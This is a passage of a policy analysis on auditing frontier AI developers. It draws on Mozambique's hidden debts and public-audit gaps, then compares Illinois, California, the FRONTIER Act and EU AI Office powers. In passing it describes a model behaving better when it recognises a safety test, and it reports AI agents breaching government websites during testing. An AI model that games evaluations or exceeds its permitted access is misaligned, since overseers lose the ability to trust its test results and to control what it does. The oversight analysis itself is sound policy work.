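Kroll also asked an independent expert to price some of the boats and aircraft, and the estimates came to about $713 million less than the invoices. For example, the invoice listed six small patrol aircraft at $7.9 million each, while the expert priced one at about $735,000, including surveillance equipment but not an allowance for delivering a complete working system. Kroll accepted that further paperwork from the contractor might explain the differences.

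An ordinary company audit had already missed where EMATUM's interest money came from. EMATUM's audited accounts for 2014 recorded that the contractor had advanced $53 million for interest payments. Bank records showed that more than $51 million had come through a SISE account, and that EMATUM had paid the interest from an account missing from its books. The audited accounts relied on a letter from the contractor and a signed statement from the chairman. The companies' external auditor, Ernst & Young, also belonged to a consortium that received $17.3 million in connection with restructuring EMATUM's debt.

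The attorney general's office published Kroll's summary on 24 June 2017. The IMF (2017) welcomed it as an important step towards transparency. CIP (2018), a Mozambican group that campaigns for public integrity, pointed out that the summary did not name the main people involved.

The courts took longer, and their first ruling came six years after the first guarantee, long after the contractor had received the money. Mozambique's Constitutional Council declared EMATUM's loan and guarantee void in June 2019, and those of the other two companies in May 2020. In July 2024, the High Court in London found that Privinvest had bribed Manuel Chang, who was finance minister at the time of the guarantees. The next month, a New York jury convicted Chang of conspiring to commit fraud and money laundering.

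### Why the checks did not work

| Body | What it could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Refuse the debt | The government did not ask it |
| Administrative Court | Check the loan agreements | The loans went ahead without its check |
| Bank of Mozambique | Approve or reject the loan agreements | The loans went ahead without its approval |
| Finance ministry | Assess the requests and refuse the guarantees | Two officials handled most of them, with no clear procedure |
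| Lenders | Withhold the money until others had made their checks | They paid out |
| External auditor | Find the missing bank account | The 2014 accounts gave a different source for the interest payments |
| Attorney general's office | Investigate and prosecute | It opened an investigation in 2015, after the last guarantee, and its auditor could not compel anyone to answer |

The main problem before the loans was that parliament relied on the finance ministry to send it the papers. Parliament could have rejected the loans, but the officials who wanted them had persuaded the ministry to keep them secret. An ordinary audit after the event had the same weakness, since an auditor who works from the ministry's list of guarantees will not find one that the ministry has left off.

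The lenders were in a better position to insist on prior review. According to a finance ministry document that Kroll reviewed, Credit Suisse had required approval from the central bank, a check by the Administrative Court and a report to the IMF before it would lend. Other papers suggested that somebody had "overcome" these conditions, but Kroll could not establish how. Prior review works best when a third party would lose by going ahead without it. A buyer of Texas bonds wants the attorney general's approval because it protects the bond in court, but the banks in Mozambique could reasonably hope that a state guarantee would hold even if the government had skipped the vote.

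The companies' legal form also helped hide the debt. An official told Kroll that the ministry would have scrutinised openly state-owned companies more closely. If a law applied only to AI developers of a certain legal form, developers could similarly avoid it by adopting a different one.

### How common the gaps are

Most audit offices have some legal power over public debt. The INTOSAI Working Group on Public Debt's *Mapping of SAIs’ mandates on the audit of public debt* (2023) draws on questionnaire answers from 19 of the group's member offices. All 19 may audit public debt, but far fewer can stop it, and only the offices in Austria, Chile and Romania reported a duty to confirm loan agreements. In Austria, the head of the audit court countersigns the federal government's debt documents to confirm that the borrowing is legal and correctly recorded in the official register.

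Respondents probably read the question in different ways, since Portugal's Court of Auditors is among the 16 offices without such a duty, despite the visas it grants. The paper also states that annual debt audits are not mandatory for 53 per cent of the offices, but it lists ten countries where debt audits are mandatory, and ten is 53 per cent of 19.

The bigger legal gap is in which debts the auditor may examine. Fourteen of the 19 offices audit debt at every level of government, while the other five, including the US Government Accountability Office, mainly cover central government. Only 11 use a definition of public debt that covers every public entity contributing to it. A narrower definition could exclude a loan to a company like ProIndicus. The sample probably makes audit offices in general look stronger than they are, because all 19 had joined a group devoted to auditing debt, and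 Mozambique's office was not among them.

An audit office with a broad mandate may still be too dependent on the government to use it. UN DESA's *Supreme audit institutions and the 2030 Agenda* (2025), a chapter of the World Public Sector Report, draws on a 2023 INTOSAI survey of 166 audit offices. Of these, 67 per cent reported that national law protected their independence fully or to a large extent. The share was below half among offices in the least developed countries and in small island states. About 10 per cent of all offices reported interference from the executive in the previous three years. The true figure could be higher, because an office under pressure from its government may not want to admit it in a survey.

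Good figures on access are harder to find, though surveys of what governments publish give some idea. UN DESA's *SAIs’ contributions to sound public financial management and stronger budgets* (2025), another chapter of the same report, cites a finding that only 57 per cent of 117 countries provide information on their total debt burden. In a different group of 76 countries, the World Bank (2025) reports that the number publishing fully accessible debt data rose from 36 in 2020 to 55 in its 2024 review. But an auditor needs the loan agreements themselves, and a government can publish its total debt while withholding some of them.

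Audit offices range in size from fewer than ten employees to more than 5,000. The 19 offices in the INTOSAI Working Group on Public Debt survey had between two and 100 public debt auditors each, with an average of 16 or 17, and eight had no auditor with a specific qualification in the subject. UN DESA reports that about 30 per cent of the offices in the larger survey had little or no independence in recruiting staff. Even an office with enough money might therefore be unable to hire the specialists it wants.

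According to UN DESA, 68 per cent of the 166 audit offices audited public debt between 2020 and 2022, while 87 per cent audited emergency pandemic spending. Roughly a third therefore went three years without a debt audit when governments were borrowing heavily. The figures do not separate offices that lacked the power or staff to audit debt from those that had other priorities.

The survey also asked the 166 offices whether governments act on performance audits. A large majority of those in the least developed countries and small island states said governments carry out their recommendations to a limited extent or not at all. Kenya's auditors found that the government had repeatedly departed from its debt strategy between 2017 and 2022. Georgia's audit office followed good practice by checking what had happened to its 2014 recommendations on debt management, but it waited until 2020 to do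 so, which is a long delay.

These failures need different remedies. A legislature can widen a mandate with an amendment, but a shortage of specialists may last for years. More staff would not have helped Mozambique's Administrative Court, because nobody had shown it the loans.

### Debts that surface years later

Surveys describe the auditors, not the debts that they missed. Horn and colleagues estimated the missing debts by comparing old and new editions of the World Bank's debt statistics. The Bank requires every country that owes it money to report its external public debt, including debts that the state has guaranteed. If a country later reports a loan that it had left out, the Bank revises the figures for past years. For a given country and year, the measure is

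H = D(latest) − D(first)

where H is the hidden debt, D(first) is the debt figure in the first edition to cover that year and D(latest) is the figure in the newest edition. Mozambique's debt for 2014 was $7.1 billion when the Bank first published it and is $8.5 billion in the latest edition. The difference of $1.4 billion is nearly 8 per cent of the country's annual output.

The 2024 version of the paper covers 51 editions, 146 developing and emerging countries and the years from 1970 to 2022. It identifies $1 trillion of borrowing that countries reported late, or 12.6 per cent of the total. The average upward revision to a country's debt in a given year was about 1 per cent of GDP, but the median was only 0.09 per cent, so most revisions are trivial and a minority are very large. Typing errors could not explain the pattern, because they would raise the figures about as often as they lowered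 them. The Bank's reporting rules have barely changed over that period, and it records debts at face value, so changes in market prices do not affect the totals.

Some finance ministries had no complete record of what their state-owned companies owed, so a revision does not prove that anyone hid the debt on purpose. Revisions were larger in countries with weak institutions, but even the countries with the strongest institutions in the sample revised their debt upwards by an average of 0.5 per cent of GDP.

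Under-reporting also varies by type of lender. Horn and colleagues found the most in loans from other governments and from private lenders other than bondholders, and very little in bonds, which trade publicly. Mozambique fits this pattern, with a public bond for tuna boats and two secret bank loans.

Hidden debts tend to build up in good years and come to light in bad ones, often when a government has defaulted or asked the IMF for help. Outsiders then have a reason to search the books and the leverage to see them. In an economic model that Horn and colleagues built on these findings, closer scrutiny benefits countries with sound finances and little hidden debt but hurts those with a lot of it. If that is right, the governments that most need an audit are the least likely to volunteer for one, and the same may well be true of companies. However, there is still little evidence on one step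 in the model. The World Bank (2026) notes that few researchers have studied how the discovery of hidden debt affects a government's borrowing costs.

A later version of the paper covers 119 editions of statistics from several international bodies, spanning up to 187 countries and more than a century, and includes rich countries and domestic debt. Horn and colleagues again found average upward revisions of about 1 per cent of GDP. They also report that nearly half of all government defaults over the past hundred years coincided with substantial upward revisions.

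All these figures are minimums, because the method counts only debts that somebody eventually reported. It would miss a loan that a government hid and then repaid if nobody ever reported it. Ranking countries by the size of their revisions is also risky, since a country that improves its auditing may find old debts and look worse than one that never checks.

The estimates also can't show how well auditors perform. The statistics record when a debt entered the figures, but not whether an auditor, a journalist, a lender or a new minister found it. They leave out loans that officials never took because they expected an auditor to object. To measure that deterrent effect, researchers would need to compare similar bodies that face different chances of an audit.

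### A correction in Senegal

In Senegal, auditors did help to correct the debt figures. The government that took office in April 2024 wrote a report on the public finances, which the country's Court of Auditors then checked. In February 2025, the court put the debt at the end of 2023 at nearly 100 per cent of GDP, while the previous government had reported about 74 per cent. Macky Sall, the president until 2024, has denied hiding any debt.

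Further work raised the total again. Finance for Development Lab's *What we learn from the new International Debt Statistics on the hidden* cites a government estimate of $39 billion at the end of 2024, or 119 per cent of GDP. The Lab applied Horn and colleagues' method to the World Bank's revised data to work out which lenders' loans had been missing and from when.

The Court of Auditors also existed while the unreported debts were building up. The main difference in 2024 seems to have been that it had better access, because the new ministers had good political reasons to disclose their predecessors' accounts. An auditor with a firm legal right to see the loan agreements and check them with the lenders would not have needed to wait for an election.

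## The case for private auditors

Many public auditors lack specialists even in government debt, a subject they have dealt with for generations. Supporters of private auditing expect the shortage to be worse in AI, because most people who can judge a model's safety work for the developers or for a few research groups. They want the law to require developers to give access to private organisations that can hire such people, with the government supervising these auditors.

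### Skill, speed and a public standard

Brundage and colleagues argue in detail for a mix of for-profit and non-profit auditors, so that the public need not trust companies that are "grading their own homework". They also don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor therefore needs experts in model testing, computer security and corporate governance. Few organisations employ all of these, so the proposal would allow auditors to subcontract or form consortia. A private auditor can assemble such a team for one job, while a government department usually has to create posts and keep to public pay scales.

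Speed matters because tests go out of date. If a new model learns to recognise a standard safety test and behaves better during it than in ordinary use, a private auditor can start writing a new test the same day. A federal agency that had put the old test into a regulation would normally have to publish a draft replacement and consider public comments before adopting it. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors a standard process but let them choose their methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing software automatically.

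Private auditors could use their freedom to go easy on a client. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The argument from skill seems the strongest of these, but skilled private auditors still need a legal mandate, as Kroll's inquiry in Mozambique showed.

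Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from mandatory audits. According to the paper, its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. The commercial interest is a reason to examine the proposed safeguards more closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels, AAL-1, as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company.

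If a developer claims that its safety team reviewed every release, an auditor working at AAL-1 might accept the company's summary of those reviews, while an auditor at AAL-2 might read the original records and interview the reviewers separately. Neither audit would rule out that the company had invented the records or coached the staff. Brundage and colleagues think the two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible, and they want governments, philanthropists and the companies to fund the research needed to make them so.

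This weakens the case for private auditors, because many people want audits because they suspect the companies of hiding things. It also creates a problem for lawmakers, since if a statute requires "an audit" without specifying a level of assurance, a developer can comply with the least thorough one available.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes such evaluators as one of three steps, alongside industry coordination and international cooperation. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

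*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases that month of their agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. An auditor who looks only at released products would miss risks that arise during testing. An embedded evaluator could ask about an odd result on the day it appeared and talk to the people who saw it.

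Evaluators who spend years working inside a company, however, may come to see its staff as colleagues and may tolerate small evasions to keep the relationship friendly. Their access also depends on the company's promise, which the company can narrow unless a contract or statute prevents it.

The voluntary accord of September 2026, officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has a similar weakness. If a company withholds a document, an auditor working under the accord has no legal remedy beyond what their contract provides. The Associated Press lists the signatories as President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Earlier in September he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", according to Lau and colleagues. The accord may still get companies used to outside auditors before a law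 requires them.

### A yearly compliance audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require an audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Supporters of the audit requirement can cite this as a sign that it is workable, though sceptics can take it as a sign that the requirement is mild.

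The law starts in two stages, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. From 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, large developers must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency that identifies the company and gives points of contact. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, so no mandatory audits will take place before then. A company that first qualifies as a large developer close to that date or later has 90 days to hire an auditor.

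Both duties begin on the same day, so an auditor who starts early in 2028 will have little compliance with the Illinois framework to examine. Many developers will already have frameworks under California's law, which should help the auditor see how well they kept their earlier promises.

The developer chooses the auditor, who must be independent and competent, including in frontier model safety. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls. Since the Act requires the developer to follow its own framework, the audit covers the commitments in that framework as well as duties such as reporting incidents. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the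 emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The word "substantially" leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment. A company that tested 19 of its 20 models on time has probably complied in substance, unless the one it skipped was the most dangerous. A good auditor would weigh the missed test by its consequences, but a less careful one might just count tests and report 95 per cent compliance.

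The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed written rules. No equivalent exists yet for AI developers, as Krywko reported, so the first auditors will largely have to work out the standard themselves. They will have the flexibility that supporters of private auditing value, but the public standard meant to limit it does not exist yet.

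### Approved auditors without audits in California

California has started by formally recognizing AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a register of them, and Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or an IVO.

Without that obligation, a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to commission an audit. Official recognition may still be useful to insurers or large customers who want an audit but cannot judge an auditor's quality. California may also find it easier to require audits later if it already knows who can carry them out. Governor Newsom's November recommendations would go further and have the state license the auditors.

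Illinois has therefore created demand for audits, and California has created a way to recognise people who could carry them out. A bill in Congress would do both for the largest developers.

### The two tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. It grew out of their June draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act, which already included IVOs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as covering subjects from workforce training to international standards. The details below come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

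| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Audit of compliance with its own framework | The same audit, plus an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |
| Who does the work | A competent third party, with no federal licence | For the assessment, an IVO with a federal licence |
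| Frequency | Every year | The audit every year, and an assessment report at least every six months |

The bill covers a company only if it passes both financial thresholds, with its affiliates included in the figures. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would fall outside both tiers, however capable its models were. The bill also lets officials raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. If better methods allowed companies to train dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

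The bill's yearly compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, but it covers compliance with the developer's framework rather than with all of the developer's legal duties. The auditor must also examine whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out, which would help identify a company whose head of safety can be ignored.

The assessment by an IVO is more ambitious. The IVO has to judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for models that it uses only internally. The bill defines these levels as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One natural reading is that a model passes if

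B > p × H

where B is the value of the expected benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring benefits worth $200 billion and thinks that a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model passes. It would still pass at 3 per cent, when the expected harm is $150 billion.

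This test allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. A developer could also decline a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk, provided the benefits already exceeded the risk. The definition does not require the benefits to reach the people who bear the risk. The IVO would have to estimate all three quantities with little evidence for any of them, and a modest change in p could reverse the result. Technical skill helps with some of this, but deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for a benefit is a political judgement. The case for having private auditors make that judgement is much weaker than the case for having them measure what a model can do.

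### Getting and losing a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, who would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules.

An applicant must submit a plan that describes its tests and methods and how it will keep them up to date. The plan must also cover how the applicant will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer has taken it, as well as the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

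Under this arrangement, the government approves methods without designing them, and two IVOs could use different tests for the same danger. If one test missed a problem, the other might catch it, an advantage over a single official test. However, the plan must be adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. An auditor can find and report a weakness but cannot ensure that a developer's model is safe.

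The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on any of these findings:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan so far that it cannot do its job properly.
- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Technological change has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties as an assessor.
- Models that it verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

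An IVO can defend itself against the last of these by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer did not carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason not to approve a weak model to please a client, but it also rewards excessive caution. An IVO that lists every conceivable weakness in every report will find it easier to defend its licence, but the developer's managers may struggle to pick out the few warnings that matter.

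The threat of losing a licence also works slowly. Before an accident, the Under Secretary would need good evidence that the IVO's judgement was wrong, and nobody else may have looked at the same records. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings. After a catastrophe, the evidence would be much clearer, but revoking the licence would not help the victims.

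### Reports and replies

An IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot hold back a finding or negotiate over the final version before officials see it. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Its lead assessor must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and the report must describe any significant limits on what the IVO could see.

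The bill then sets a series of deadlines. Suppose the report arrives on 1 March and recommends better protection for a model's weights.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do |
| 22 March | Within seven days of that reply, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
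| 31 March | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

These deadlines are much shorter than the six months that Uganda's parliament has to debate its auditor's findings. Fourteen days is long enough to plan a repair but often not to complete one. That may be why the bill lets the company describe action it "intends to take", although planned repairs are harder to audit than completed ones.

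A faster procedure applies when an earlier finding no longer holds, for example because a model has developed an ability that defeats an existing safeguard. The IVO must send the developer a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer receiving the supplemental report. This comes close to the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues want for audit findings. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

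The bill's section on IVOs does not expressly require the developer to adopt the recommendations. A company could meet every deadline while describing a weak response and receiving an opinion that it is inadequate. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to set out when corrective action becomes mandatory, so the bill's practical force depends in large part on rules that nobody has written yet.

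### Legal immunity for the assessor

Under the July text, people who suffer losses from an AI catastrophe could not normally sue an IVO that held a licence when it assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a business that lost only property could not use it. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. As a matter of law, an IVO that acted consistently with its duties under the bill and the official rules has not committed wilful misconduct.

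The immunity makes some sense for a new industry, because an organisation with 50 staff could not pay for a disaster that cost billions and might not find insurance against one. Without immunity, careful people might avoid becoming assessors. The immunity covers the IVO and not the developer, so it avoids the worst danger of a safety certificate that works like the attorney general's approval of a Texas bond.

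The bill still goes further than Brundage and colleagues recommend. They want "targeted" legal protection that depends on auditors following established best practices and does not leave a gap in liability. Under the bill, an IVO that held a licence keeps its immunity even if it was careless, unless its carelessness amounted to wilful misconduct. Fear of being sued would therefore do little to keep IVOs careful, and the bill would rely mainly on the licensing system to do so.

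### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that passed committee that summer had reached the House floor.

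The sponsors are also revising the bill. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text had not appeared by the end of that month, so the July provisions on licences and immunity could change too.

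The revision matters for Illinois because a state audit that covers all of a developer's duties could count as more protective than a federal audit of its framework alone. But the federal scheme adds an adequacy assessment for the largest companies, so courts might have to compare the laws clause by clause.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The FRONTIER Act may also face competition. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch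 Bill* (2026).

### A thin market

Critics doubt that there are enough qualified auditors. The FRONTIER Act gives very large developers up to a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. The duty never starts if no organisation qualifies, and if only one does, it starts for all very large developers and they have to compete for that one assessor.

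If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of December. If the first IVO received its licence in April 2028, developers would have until April 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until that autumn. A delay of more than two years is a serious drawback given how quickly the models have been improving.

IVOs would also have few clients. If five companies met the threshold and three IVOs held licences, each IVO would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income. That would make it hard for an IVO to tell a client that the client's safeguards had failed.

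Supporters can reply that a legal duty makes the market grow, because few people will build an audit firm without some assurance of customers. Brundage and colleagues would also increase demand by including audits in government purchasing rules and encouraging insurers to cover AI risks explicitly. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract specialised work, though the IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment. A government inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, so the shortage does not by itself favour a public body. It is a better reason to start with a few developers and train more auditors before extending the duty.

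### Capture by companies and by governments

Capture happens when an overseer begins to serve the interests of those it oversees. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, and a waiting period for staff who move between developers and auditors. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and has IVOs check whether their own personnel and leaders are independent. Who should pay, which comes up later in the debate, may matter more than any of these measures.

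These remedies make the shortage worse. People who know how a frontier developer works have often worked for one, so a two-year waiting period would exclude some of the best candidates. Looser independence rules would allow more people to become auditors but give the public less reason to trust them. A tolerable compromise might be to impose waiting periods on the people who lead an assessment and lighter rules on the technical staff they supervise.

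Governments can capture private auditors too. The Under Secretary is a political appointee who could license lenient IVOs or declare a strict one's methods obsolete. The bill's licensing provisions give an IVO far less job security than INTOSAI recommends for the heads of public audit offices. Supporters of private auditing can fairly reply that an ordinary government department would be even more exposed to political pressure, since the same politicians would appoint its head and set its budget. Several private IVOs would be harder to silence than one official, unless they all depended on the same person's approval.

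### Barriers to new auditors

Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but it can also protect the first organisations to obtain a licence. A newcomer with an unfamiliar method would have to persuade officials that every part of its plan was adequate, while established auditors could point to methods the government had already accepted. The cost of secure facilities and specialist staff would add to this advantage. Over time, a few large firms with similar methods could dominate the market, and the private system would lose much of the variety its supporters want.

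Dropping the licence would make it easier for new auditors to enter the market, but a developer could then hire a friendly newcomer with no track record. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered accreditation, with endorsements for particular specialities. A small security firm could qualify to audit how developers protect model weights without showing that it could also assess biological risks. The FRONTIER Act allows such a firm to work as a subcontractor, but it would depend on a licensed IVO for contracts and have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

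Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, their independence and the barriers to entry. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, probably before any developer had to hire an IVO.

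## The case for a government inspectorate

Even when private firms do the auditing, the hardest jobs fall to the state. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would license the assessors, courts would fine a developer that withheld records, and a cabinet member would decide whether to halt a dangerous model. Supporters of a government inspectorate want the state to do the auditing as well, through a public body whose own officials examine the developers.

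A law can require a developer to open its files to a private auditor, but if the developer refuses, the auditor has to ask another body to punish it. Kroll, for example, had no power to impose fines as a private auditor in Mozambique. A government inspectorate with that power can fine the developer directly.

Governments also know things that private auditors don't. An intelligence agency may know which foreign group is trying to steal a model's weights, or which step in building a weapon most people fail at. In 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration began working with Anthropic to test its models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, a subject on which many correct answers are secret. But governments can give private auditors security clearances, as they do with defence contractors, so secrecy is a stronger reason to involve officials than to exclude private auditors.

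A tax-funded inspectorate does not lose income when it upsets a developer. It could also have the power to stop a dangerous activity. A private auditor who finds a model about to cause a disaster can only warn others, and few people would want one company to be able to shut down another.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports a milder role for the state. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so laws like California's SB 53 let them design their own safeguards, while government bodies check their claims about those safeguards. The officials who do this still need to be able to tell a good safeguard from a bad one.

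### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union has come closest to creating an inspectorate. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones, which may pose "systemic risks" such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces these rules. The Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out the Office's powers, as amended to July 2026.

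The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where discussions are not enough.

The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91, is to request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they say.

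Under Article 92, the office may then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can do so to check compliance if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These powers let the office investigate when something looks wrong, but they don't oblige it to examine every developer once a year.

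Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may include source code, model weights and the computers that run the model, and it can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see which tests they ran and prepare its next model to pass them.

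The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management or staff. Developers can object to an expert but cannot choose one, so the state can use private expertise without letting companies pick a lenient auditor.

The evaluation powers cover models better than people. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviewing staff or entering a company's offices, although Maurice Chiodo has criticized AI audits on the grounds that auditors need access to people more than documents. The office could send a company written questions about who objected to a release, but the company's lawyers would probably write the answers.

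Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Commission may also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make legally binding before closing the matter. This is one of the few ways a safety promise can become enforceable without a new law.

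Article 101 sets the maximum fine as

F = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

where T is the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and one with €100 million could still pay €15 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower limit of 1 per cent for refusing information or access, but the Act's text applies the 3 per cent limit to those failures too. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

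In urgent cases, the European Commission can act before it opens proceedings. Its rules of July 2026 allow temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. A dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule would not meet the second condition. The power to withdraw a model also does little when a developer keeps the model for its own use. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to require safeguards.

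### Four months of letters

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

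More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information. According to Mondaq, most of the letters covered copyright and transparency and went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks. A separate set covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but Article 91 requires it to answer one about a general-purpose model.

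Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not at first name the companies that received the safety questions. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said that a company that thinks its own system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. Companies may not follow that advice, so the power to keep a model off the market matters.

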